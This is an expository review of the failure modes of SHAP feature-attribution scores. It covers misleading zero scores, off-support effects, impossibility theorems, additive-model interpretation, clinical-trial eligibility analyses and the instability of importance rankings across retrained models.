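Averaging the absolute scores over all cases removes the problem in this example. The scores of x₁ in the four rows, from top to bottom, are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, so its mean absolute score is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for x₂. A bar chart of these means would show that the model uses both features. This kind of zero is more likely to mislead someone who reads the explanation of a single prediction, such as a doctor with one patient, than someone who ranks features over a whole dataset.

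Huang and Marques-Silva's original example is a model that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. In the case (1, 1, 1), the minimal sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant, but x₁ scores 0. In the case (1, 0, 1), x₃ is irrelevant because the model outputs x₂ whenever x₁ is 1, but x₃ scores 1/8. An irrelevant feature can even get the largest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a tree with four features in which the one irrelevant feature scores 0.17 and each of the three relevant ones scores −0.12.

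One could dismiss these models as toys whose outputs take only a few values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, therefore built a model with two features that take any value from −0.5 to 1.5, all equally likely:

- if x₁ is at least 0.5, the output is x₁
- if x₁ and x₂ are both below 0.5, the output is x₂ − 2
- if x₁ is below 0.5 and x₂ is not, the output is x₂ + 1

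In the case (1, 1), x₁ again adds and subtracts the same amount, this time 0.5, so it scores 0, while x₂ scores 0.5. This model's output jumps when x₁ crosses 0.5, so they also constructed a Lipschitz-continuous version, meaning one with a limit on how steeply its output can change. Finally, they argued that rounding off the remaining corners makes the models as smooth as desired, so smoothness does not prevent misleading scores.

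Under the same formula, a small change in x₁ makes its score nonzero. With x₂ still at 1, x₁ scores 0.1 if its value is 1.1 and −0.1 if its value is 0.9, so the score changes sign at x₁ = 1. When features are continuous, few cases will fall exactly on such a point, but many may fall close to it and get small scores.

### A different question, and different scores

One objection is that relevance and Shapley scores measure different things. A model may still use a feature that is irrelevant to one particular prediction. In the tree above, x₂ determines the output when x₁ is 0 but makes no difference when x₁ is 1. SHAP compares the prediction with the average over all cases, including those with x₁ = 0, so x₂ gets some credit.

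Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) and doubt that the scores could have any meaning that would not mislead their users. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they also note that Strumbelj and Kononenko, who used Shapley values to explain classifiers in 2010, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The axioms guarantee this only for a feature that never influences the output, but a reader could easily take it to apply to a feature that merely has no influence in the case at hand.

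The objection succeeds against most of the examples in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. Shapley scores have a definite meaning, the average change in the expected output as features become known, even if few readers would guess it. But the objection doesn't account for the zero for x₁ in the tree. Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 in the case (1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 1.5, so the model uses x₁ there under any reasonable definition of use.

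Létoffé and colleagues propose to keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. Their version gives a group of features a payoff of 1 if its values determine the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the tree, the payoff is 1 for x₁ alone and for both features together, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For the three-feature model and the case (1, 1, 1), x₂ scores 2/3 and the other two score 1/6 each. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The method also works for models that output categories instead of numbers.

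These scores lack some of SHAP's advantages. They always add up to 1 instead of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and they are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For numerical outputs, the researcher also has to decide how small a change counts as no change. To establish that a group of features fixes the prediction, the researcher has to consider all combinations of the other features' values, including ones that never occur in reality.

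Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, can check the condition on a sample of rows instead, such as the training data. This is fast, but it can bring back a problem with exact matching that Sundararajan and Najmi found in conditional SHAP. If no one else in the sample has a patient's exact copper level, copper alone "fixes" the prediction, because the patient's own row is the only one left to check.

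The same paper compares the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers to 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers take this as further evidence against SHAP, but it supports equally well the objection that the two kinds of score measure different things. It also doesn't show how often a feature that matters scores zero.

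### Zero in every real case

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the averages that appear in bar charts. They asked whether we can discard a feature if its interventional score is zero for every case that can occur in the data. In their sense, a feature can be discarded if the model gives the same output for any two cases that differ only in that feature.

One counterexample has two features and data that lie on a ring in the plane. On the ring, the model's output varies with both features, yet the first feature scores 0 at every point. This is possible because interventional SHAP evaluates the model at many inputs outside the data's support, either in the hole of the ring or beyond its outer edge. The model's outputs at those inputs can be chosen to cancel out the first feature's effect on the ring.

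To find these outputs, the researchers used linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. They divided the plane into a grid and treated the model's output in each cell as a variable. They constrained the first feature's score to be zero in every cell with data, then maximised the difference between the outputs of two cells that differed only in that feature.

The effect also occurs in a much smaller example, where the data are a very coarse ring of four equally common cases, (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The model is f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²). In the first two cases x₂ is 0, so the output is x₁. In the other two x₁ is 0, so the output is 0, which is also x₁. The model therefore outputs x₁ on all the real data.

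For the case (1, 0), the interventional payoffs are:

- neither feature known: (−1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0
- only x₁ known: (1 + 1 − 3 − 3) / 4 = −1
- only x₂ known: (−1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0
- both known: 1

x₁ lowers the payoff by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second, so it scores 0, while x₂ scores 1. By symmetry, x₁ also scores 0 in the case (−1, 0), and in the remaining two cases all payoffs are 0. The mean absolute score is therefore 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. A researcher who dropped x₁ because of the bar chart would remove the only feature needed to calculate the predictions.

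This happens because the model outputs −3 at the off-support inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1), where it reverses the effect of x₁ and triples its size. No test on real cases could reveal this behavior. An audit can miss a model's reliance on a feature for the same reason, since the model can behave differently on real people than on the artificial rows that SHAP evaluates.

### When a zero does justify removal

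The scores in these examples are zero only where there are data, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this is the only reason a zero score can be misleading. They define the extended support as the set of all combinations of values that the features can take separately, so it pairs any age with any blood pressure. In the four-case example, it contains all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1. They prove that a feature's interventional score is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on the feature anywhere on it.

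The proof writes a feature's score as the average payoff just after the feature joins a group minus the average payoff just before. The "before" average can't depend on the feature's value, because the feature is still unknown. If the score is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the "after" average can't depend on the feature either. The difficult step is to show that the model itself then can't depend on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this by proving that the mapping from a model to its "after" averages can be reversed without reintroducing a dependence on the feature.

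So when every combination of feature values can occur, scores of zero throughout the data are enough to show that a feature is unused. This is why the bar chart had to show that the tree with two yes-or-no features used x₁, even though x₁ scored zero in two of the four rows.

In practice, scores are small rather than exactly zero. A second theorem covers this case for models whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, such as predicted probabilities. If a feature's mean absolute score is at most ε, some function that doesn't use the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features. For this to hold, both the scores and their mean must be computed over data in which all features vary independently.

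A third theorem gives the same guarantee for KernelSHAP, with an added error term for the limited sample. The guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly. This is useful because researchers usually have only KernelSHAP's estimates, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues know of no result that limits how far those estimates can be from the true values.

The theorems lead to a simple procedure:

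1. Take the table of data and shuffle each column separately, so that every value stays in its column but moves to a random row.
2. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table with the original model, using the shuffled rows both as background data and as the cases to explain.
3. Average the absolute scores of each feature.

In the four-case example, the shuffled data would contain rows such as (1, 1), where x₁ scores −2. When all nine combinations appear in their expected proportions, both features have a mean absolute score of 0.5, and x₁ no longer looks unused. The procedure needs no change to the SHAP software or the model.

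The result also shows that a high score after shuffling doesn't prove that a feature is necessary. On the real data the model's output equals x₁, so x₂ is unnecessary, yet it scores as high as x₁. Shuffling reveals everything the model does with a feature, including what it does only with rows that never occur. It is therefore a cautious test that can justify removing a feature but may also lead researchers to keep features they don't need.

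The guarantee for small scores is weak when there are many features. With the 31 variables of the hypertension study, d² is 961. A function that always outputs 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from a probability, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25 for any model. The theorem guarantees a smaller error only if the mean absolute score is below 0.25/961, or about 0.00026. The true error may be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but a short bar alone isn't enough for researchers to cite the theorem.

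The error in the theorem is also an average over the shuffled data. If the features are strongly correlated, realistic rows may make up only a small part of the shuffled table, and the error on them could be larger. Even a small average error over real patients can hide a large error for a few. If a rare test result changes the predicted risk by 0.5 for one patient in a thousand and by nothing for the others, leaving it out produces a mean squared error of only 0.00025, but the omission would matter a great deal to that patient.

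Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure to people who will use SHAP averages to select features anyway. They don't recommend it as the first choice, since better methods exist.

### How often trained models do this

Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers constructed or found by exhaustive search. Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions that take four yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output. In 11.9% of the functions, a relevant feature scored exactly zero in at least one case. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at least once, and in 99.7%, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero score at least once.

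These percentages are easy to misread. A function counts if even one of its 16 cases has a mismatch. The search also gives every possible function equal weight, whereas training favours functions that fit real patterns.

Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public benchmark datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features, and calculated exact scores for all 3,200 possible cases. No feature that was relevant by the logical definition scored zero. However, irrelevant features outranked relevant ones in 3% of the cases for one dataset and in more than half for three others. We can't conclude much from six small trees about a model like XGBoost with thousands of trees and continuous measurements.

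In the same experiment, the SHAP software reproduced the exact ranking of features in only 3.5% of the 3,200 cases, so estimation error may also be part of the reason a feature ranks at the bottom of a list.

There is even less evidence for zeros that extend over all the real data. The ring and the similar examples in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' paper come from the linear program, not from training. A trained model would have to hit the cancelling values by accident, and exact cancellation across thousands of patients seems very unlikely unless someone designed it. Partial cancellation is more plausible. Training barely constrains what a model does with off-support inputs, so its behaviour there could make a feature's bar shorter or longer than the feature's role in real predictions justifies. The usual size of this effect is unknown, but researchers could measure it by computing the averages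 for published models with and without shuffled columns.

A more common mistake, which doesn't require cancellation, is to conclude from a zero score that a feature has no effect on the response. A model may ignore a feature because a correlated one can stand in for it, as the Lasso did with some of the causal genes in Chen and colleagues' simulation. The interventional scores of those genes were correctly zero in every patient, and shuffling their columns would not have changed the scores. The zeros would have justified removing the genes from that model, but the genes still affected the response.

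## Whether a score shows how the prediction would change

For the model f(x) = x², with background data in which x is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, the average prediction is 1/3. At x = 0.5 the prediction is 0.25, so x gets a negative score, 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08. But raising x to 0.6 would raise the prediction to 0.36.

When inputs interact, an input can have a Shapley score of 0 even though changing it would change the prediction. Let f = x₁x₂, where the two inputs are independent and both average 0. For the case (0, 3), the interventional payoff is 0 whether we fix neither input, one of them or both, so both scores are 0. But raising x₁ by 1 adds 3 to the output.

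These scores are correct. A score of −0.08 means that replacing 0.5 with a random value from the background would raise the output by 0.08 on average. But how the output changes when x goes up a little depends on the model's slope at that point, which a comparison with the background doesn't measure.

Applied papers often use the same wording for both claims. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses interventional TreeSHAP, states that a positive score means the feature "generally increases the output of the model". This is roughly right if it means that the patient's actual value puts the predicted risk above average. But a positive score doesn't imply that a higher value would give a higher risk, as x₂ showed in the linear model f = 2x₁ − x₂.

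### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that, for many kinds of model, no rule, however sophisticated, can reliably infer from the scores how a prediction would change.

They treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The user has one case and wants to know how the output responds when one feature varies within a window around its current value and the other features stay the same. The two candidate answers might be that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user looks at the scores and picks an answer by any rule, including a randomized one.

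Two numbers measure the quality of a rule. With "rises" as the default answer, specificity is the probability that the rule answers "rises" when the output rises, and sensitivity is the probability that it answers "falls" when the output falls. Both are worst cases, so specificity is the lowest such probability among all the models under consideration whose output rises, and sensitivity is the lowest among those whose output falls. A perfect rule has 1 for both. For any rule that ignores the scores, the two numbers add up to 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "falls" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

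The theorem is that looking at the scores doesn't help:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The result applies to every method with two properties. The scores must sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data, and in an additive model, each feature's score must equal the score it would get if its own term were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of the model along a straight line from a reference case to the case being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

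There are two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and some of the background data must lie outside the window. Second, the class of models must include models that match either candidate answer inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks built from the common ReLU units meet the second condition if they are large enough, because they can then reproduce any such function. Linear models don't meet it, because their slope is the same everywhere.

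The proof changes the model far from the case. Suppose x is again equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the case is x = 0, and the window runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Here are two models:

- Rising: the output is x down to x = −0.5, and below that point it follows a line with slope 9.
- Falling: the output is −x down to x = −0.5, and below that point it follows a line with slope 7.

Both models predict 0 at x = 0, and both have an average prediction of −0.5, so x scores 0.5 in both. A user who sees only the score can't tell which model produced it. The proof constructs such a pair for any case, any two responses and any score, by adjusting the slope of a line outside the window until the average prediction gives that score. The same method can give any two different scores to models that behave identically near the case.

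This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for every model in a rich class, but training might seldom produce models with a sudden slope of 9. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the score has the wrong sign in a very simple class, f = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed at 2 or more and a comes from a standard normal distribution. The case being explained is x = 1, and in the background data xⁿ averages some number m between 1/2 and 1, while x averages 0. The slope at the case is na − 1, and the score is a(1 − m) − 1. Their signs differ whenever a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). That range always includes the numbers from 1/2 to 2, so the score has the wrong sign at least 28.6% of the time.

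With n = 2, m = 0.75 and a = 1, for instance, the slope is +1 and the score is −0.75. For n = 2, the sign is wrong between 29% and 31% of the time. Ignoring the score and always answering "falls" would be wrong 31% of the time, so using the sign is barely more accurate. However, a user who knew the form of the model could use the score's value to find the exact slope for any model in this class. In the example, the user would solve −0.75 = 0.25a − 1 to get a = 1, and then calculate the slope from a.

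### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces models on which SHAP fails, using eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were image collections. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks with different random seeds and picked 20 test cases.

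They established the correct answers by running the networks. For each case and feature, they made 20 copies of the case that differed only in that feature, spread over 10% of its range in either direction. One task was to tell whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down. The other was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more across the copies than in 80% of comparable tests. They answered "up" if the score exceeded a threshold and "sensitive" if its absolute value did, trying 40 thresholds for each task.

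SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all the experiments. The researchers also tested three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case. The gradient is the slope of the output in each feature, SmoothGrad averages the slopes at random points nearby, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs at such points and reports its coefficients. These methods did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets but also failed on others, and on images all the methods did about as well as guessing. The paper presents these results as curves without summary figures, so it is hard to say how close SHAP came to guessing on each dataset.

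SHAP would have failed the direction task even on linear models. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so a feature with a positive coefficient gets a positive score for people above the mean and a negative one for people below it. If people are spread evenly around the mean, the rule "high score means up" is right half the time. Dividing the score by the distance from the mean would give the coefficient exactly, but the rule doesn't do this. Gradients and LIME report the coefficient, at least approximately, so the rule works for them. The experiment is good evidence against the common habit of reading a direction from a score's sign, but weaker evidence about what a careful reader could learn from the scores.

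Applied studies also often explain tree models, which these experiments did not include. Gradients are not an alternative for these models, because a tree's output is constant between its splits and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Curves of scores in additive models

Researchers usually have scores for hundreds or thousands of cases, and in some models these reveal what a single score can't. An additive model has the form f = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with one function per feature. Learning a feature's value then changes the payoff by the same amount whichever other features are already known, so the interventional score of feature j is

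φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ

The average is the same for everyone, so a plot of each person's score against their value for the feature traces the function fⱼ, shifted up or down. The difference between two people's scores is exactly how much the output would change if we gave one person the other's value. In the model f = x², the score is −0.08 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.6. The difference of 0.11 is the true increase from 0.25 to 0.36, even though the score at 0.5 has the wrong sign.

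Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this as part of a more general result. It holds for interventional scores however strongly the features depend on each other, but for conditional scores it requires independent features, because otherwise a feature's score also includes effects of the features correlated with it. They also tested the result on an additive model they had trained on real data. Using KernelSHAP with its default settings, they found that the scores of the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature, including its sudden steps.

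This is consistent with the impossibility theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues construct additive models in their proof, so even if we know a model is additive, a single score doesn't reliably show how the prediction would change. A second score, at another value of x, can be enough, though. In the example of the rising and falling models, x scores 0.5 in both at x = 0, but at x = 0.1 it scores 0.6 in the rising model and 0.4 in the falling one.

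Additive models are also often accurate enough. Bordt and von Luxburg compared one with boosted trees, random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which predicts from the most similar known cases) on four datasets. The additive model performed fairly well, although some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets. A researcher who mainly wants response curves may therefore lose little accuracy by fitting an additive model, and can plot its functions directly without SHAP.

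### What happens to interactions

Most of the models that people explain with SHAP are not additive. Bordt and von Luxburg show how interactions enter the scores by splitting any model into parts: one for each feature alone, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

where the sums run over all the pairs, triples and larger groups that include i. Each interaction is shared equally among the features involved.

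If the inputs to f = x₁x₂ are independent and average 0, the model consists only of an interaction, and each feature's score is half the output. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 3 raises the output by 3, but the score of x₁ rises by only 1.5. The other 1.5 goes to x₂, whose value hasn't changed. A curve of scores for x₁ would show half the true response at x₂ = 3.

A single number per feature also can't show whether the features interact. For the case (1, 1), the models x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both predict 1 and give both features a score of 1/2. But if x₁ rises to 2, the output rises to 2 in the multiplicative model and only to 1.5 in the additive one.

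Plotting a feature's scores against its values can at least reveal that interactions exist. In an additive model, everyone with the same value for a feature has the same interventional score, so the dots form a thin line. If the dots form a wide band and the scores were computed precisely, the feature interacts with others. Bordt and von Luxburg give an example in which a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts income and the scores for age scatter widely around a general trend. When they reported interactions separately instead of including them in the scores, the dots moved closer to a single curve.

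When the dots form a thin line, a threshold read from such a plot, like the 50,000 tons of pollutants that Zhang and colleagues found for wastewater, is therefore more credible as a claim about how the prediction would change. When the dots form a wide band, the prediction for an individual region may have a different threshold or none at all.

An explanation can report interactions separately, but this soon becomes impractical as the groups of features get larger. Bordt and von Luxburg do this with n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group that gets its own number. In a test with up to a million samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken far too many samples. Readers would also have many numbers to interpret, since 31 features form 465 pairs and 4,495 triples.

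### What the reader must already know about the model

Even a thin line of dots shows the model only at values that occur in the data. Reading the line between the dots requires an assumption about how fast the prediction can change. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what a reader can learn from an explanation, given such assumptions.

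They start with all the models the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one case rules out every model that predicts something else for it, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict on a random sample of other cases. This is a low bar, since ruling out a few possibilities near the original case is enough.

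Interventional SHAP scores don't reliably show how the prediction would change if the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. A person's scores depend only on the average prediction and on the model's output for rows that share at least one value with that person. If features vary continuously, a new person almost never shares an exact value with the person whose scores we have. A deep enough tree can put each new person in a tiny leaf and predict anything there, without changing the outputs that determine the scores. The vulnerability remains even with the scores of any finite number of people, and even if the model is additive and each of its functions is a tree of unlimited depth.

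The result for additive models is compatible with Bordt and von Luxburg's because the two concern different questions. Suppose two patients have copper levels of 5.1 and 5.2. In an additive model, the difference between their copper scores is exactly how much the prediction would change if the first patient had the second one's level. But if the model can jump anywhere between those levels, we can't infer from that difference what would happen at 5.15. The theorem assumes continuous features, so it doesn't cover the rounded ones that are common in real data, such as age in years, where many people share the same value.

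SHAP does become informative once the reader knows a limit on the depth of the tree. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so it can't give every new person an arbitrary prediction. A similar argument could in principle help with boosted trees, but it would hardly constrain a large model in practice. A sum of trees can be rewritten as one tree, whose depth can be as large as the depths of all the original trees added together. For the model of deaths in the American health survey, which has 6,765 trees, this may be many thousands of levels.

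Correlation between features can make the problem worse. Günther and colleagues consider models that are constant on each cell of a grid. SHAP is informative about these models if all combinations of feature values can occur, but not if two features are always equal and the reader knows that the average prediction is zero. In that case, the model's outputs for combinations that cannot occur can produce the observed scores, whatever the model does on real cases.

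These negative results use a strict standard, because they count only conclusions that are certain. Günther and colleagues leave open what a reader could conclude with high probability. Someone who has found that one kind of model rarely gives similar patients very different predictions can reasonably learn something from its scores, if that experience is correct. Günther and colleagues recommend that explanations include information about the model's complexity or stability. They also accept that SHAP can be a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. But an informative explanation may still be too weak to be useful, so they treat their standard as a minimum requirement.

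### Asking the model directly

Anyone with access to the model can test how its prediction changes instead of inferring this from scores. For example, a researcher can enter a higher copper level for a patient into the hypertension model and see whether the predicted risk rises.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the question is whether the output changes anywhere in a range of values. They assume a limit L on how steeply the output can change. The user picks n random values within a distance δ of the original one and reports a response if the output differs from the original at any of them. If the model doesn't respond, the user never reports a response, so the specificity is 1. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the sensitivity is

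1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a model with L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of at least 1% in the output, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4. Five runs then give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The number of model runs needed grows quickly if several features can change together. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, the features are ten pixels where an X-ray may have a watermark, which the model ought to ignore. The fraction becomes 0.4¹⁰, and a sensitivity of 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. They prove that no method that has to work for all models with the same limit on steepness can do much better. But computing SHAP scores can also take many runs. Their experiments on tabular data used 500 samples of feature groups and 100 background rows, which can amount to 50,000 runs for a single case.

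Tree models have sudden jumps, so this formula doesn't apply to them, but there is an even simpler method for a single feature. If all other features stay the same, the output can change only at the values where some tree splits on that feature. Running the model once between each pair of neighbouring split values, and once beyond each end, therefore gives the whole response curve exactly. If the hypertension model splits on copper at 300 different values, this takes 301 runs per patient.

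Such a curve holds for one patient, so a researcher must repeat the calculation for many patients to make a general statement. The curve may also include off-support inputs. For example, if a researcher raises a patient's weight but leaves the waist measurement unchanged, the inputs may describe a person who couldn't exist. The curve still correctly shows how the model's prediction changes, but there is little reason to expect a real patient to follow it.

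Günther and colleagues find that another kind of answer, the nearest input that the model classifies differently, remains informative even for trees of unlimited depth because it guarantees that no smaller change would alter the classification. A rejected loan applicant might want to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision. But in practice, software searches for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest, so it doesn't provide this guarantee.

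### A test case from clinical trials

Bilodeau and colleagues criticise one applied study in particular, by Liu and colleagues (2021), on who may take part in lung cancer trials. Trials exclude many patients through eligibility criteria, such as limits on laboratory values. Liu and colleagues built a tool called Trial Pathfinder to find out which criteria matter. According to Siranosian's *A conversation with James Zou* (2022), the tool uses records from ordinary care to compare survival in groups of patients selected by different criteria.

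The measure is the hazard ratio, which is the rate of death under the treatment divided by the rate under the alternative, so a lower number favours the treatment. According to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, each criterion's score is the average change in the hazard ratio when the criterion is added, over all combinations of the others. In a passage quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with scores near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio. Bilodeau and colleagues object that, by their theorem, such conclusions may be no more reliable than random guessing.

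The theorem doesn't fit this study well. Its proof needs a feature that varies continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. A criterion has only two values, since it either applies or doesn't. When a criterion is left out, the researchers don't need to fill in a value for it, because they can select patients without applying it and recalculate the hazard ratio. If there were only one criterion, its score would be the hazard ratio with it minus the hazard ratio without it. That difference is the effect the researchers want to know, and there would be no distant region where the model could be changed as the proof requires.

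With several criteria, the conclusion can still fail because of interactions. The table shows two invented trials with two criteria each.

| | Criteria that offset each other | Criteria that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio with neither | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hazard ratio with A only | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hazard ratio with B only | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hazard ratio with both | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **Score of A** | 0 | −0.05 |
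| **Change if A is dropped from the full trial** | −0.10 | 0 |

In the left column, A scores zero, but dropping it from the full trial changes the hazard ratio by 0.10. In the right column, A has a nonzero score, but dropping it changes nothing because B alone has the same effect. This kind of overlap seems likely in real trials, where several criteria may exclude the same frail patients. Bilodeau and colleagues are right that a score near zero doesn't prove that a criterion has no effect, but this is because the score averages interactions, not for the reason in their proof.

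Liu and colleagues also had better evidence than the scores, since they calculated the hazard ratio for the relaxed set of criteria. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the number of eligible patients doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* gives the same change but describes it as an increase. A decrease is more plausible, because the method keeps the criteria that lower the hazard ratio and drops the rest. Either way, the figure comes from selecting the patients and measuring the result, so it doesn't depend on what a score near zero means.

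Later studies that used the method made the same check, and sometimes found large changes. *Data-driven trial design* (Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to trials of the drug dupilumab for asthma and for COPD, a chronic lung disease. The study divided the rate of flare-ups with the drug by the rate without it. For COPD, keeping only 9 of 29 criteria raised the number of eligible patients from 4,333 to 118,739, and the ratio fell from 0.51 to 0.35. For asthma, the ratio fell from 0.48 to 0.43. The paper describes the estimates as having changed by less than 10% from the original trials, but its table gives 0.77 for the original COPD trial.

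*Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* tested the method on nine trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It dropped criteria that excluded at least 5% of patients and scored −0.01 or higher. In one trial, dropping three of the 20 criteria lowered the hazard ratio for disease progression or death from 0.64 to 0.47. With only 141 patients before the change and 228 after, the confidence intervals were wide (0.39 to 1.05 and 0.32 to 0.70), so chance could explain much of the difference. The study's two databases sometimes gave different results for which criteria to drop from the same trial.

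In both studies, the researchers chose the criteria and measured the improvement on the same patient records. Criteria that looked harmful by chance were more likely to be dropped, which would make the remaining criteria look better than they are. Measuring the hazard ratio on patients whose records were not used to choose the criteria would remove this bias.

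## Whether importance rankings survive retraining and recoding

The problems described so far can affect any single fitted model. A published ranking usually comes from one model, but its readers want to learn about copper and body mass index, not about one particular XGBoost run. If another run on the same data is just as accurate but ranks the features differently, the published order is partly due to chance.

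### Why equally accurate models disagree

Suppose an outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Model A predicts 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, and model B predicts 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂. Model A differs from x₁ + x₂ by 0.2(x₁ − x₂), which is small because the features are nearly equal. Its variance is 0.004, compared with 3.9 for x₁ + x₂. Model B is off by the same amount, so neither model is more accurate. But if the features have the same distribution, the interventional mean absolute score of x₁ is 1.5 times that of x₂ in model A, while that of x₂ is 1.5 times that of x₁ in model B.

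Boosted trees tend to create such imbalances. The first tree splits on whichever feature fits slightly better in its training rows. After that, the other feature can add only what the first left unexplained. XGBoost users often train each tree on a random sample of the rows, so the random seed can determine which feature the model relies on more. The Lasso may keep one feature and drop the other. A random forest trains its trees independently and averages them, so one tree's reliance on a feature doesn't affect the next tree.

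### A theorem about rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can fully avoid this problem. They consider three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

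Other papers use "completeness" for the property that scores sum to the prediction, which has nothing to do with this theorem.

The proof uses a model A that gives x₁ a higher score than x₂ and a model B that does the reverse. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say x₁ above x₂. If the ranking is stable, it also applies to model B, but it is not faithful to model B because x₂ has the higher score there. A ranking with x₂ above x₁ fails for model A in the same way.

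The proof assumes only that two models rank a pair of features differently. It doesn't use correlation, accuracy or the Shapley formula, so switching to another importance measure doesn't avoid the problem. In one of the paper's experiments, rankings were unstable for 41% of feature pairs under TreeSHAP and 91% under permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when one column is shuffled. Accuracy still matters in practice, because researchers could discard one of the models if it were clearly worse.

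The theorem applies even if only one model in a thousand ranks two features differently from the rest, so it doesn't show how often rankings change. Caraker and colleagues give a rate for interchangeable features. If swapping two columns makes no difference to how the data arise, and the training method treats all columns alike, each order will appear in half of all training runs. In their experiments, many strongly correlated pairs keep their order, although their abstract describes the ranking of collinear pairs in general as a coin flip.

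Conditional SHAP helps only partly. It gives a feature and its exact copy equal scores, as in the earlier example, so there is no ranking to reverse. But if the correlation between two features is below 1, equally accurate models make slightly different predictions, and their conditional scores may still rank the features in opposite orders, though the gaps between the scores should be small.

### How lopsided boosted trees become

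Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much a boosted model overweights the feature that gets ahead. For two equally useful features with correlation ρ, they derive

score of the leading feature / score of the other = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.95 the ratio is about 10. The formula holds because, once x₁ is known, only a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of x₂ remains unexplained.

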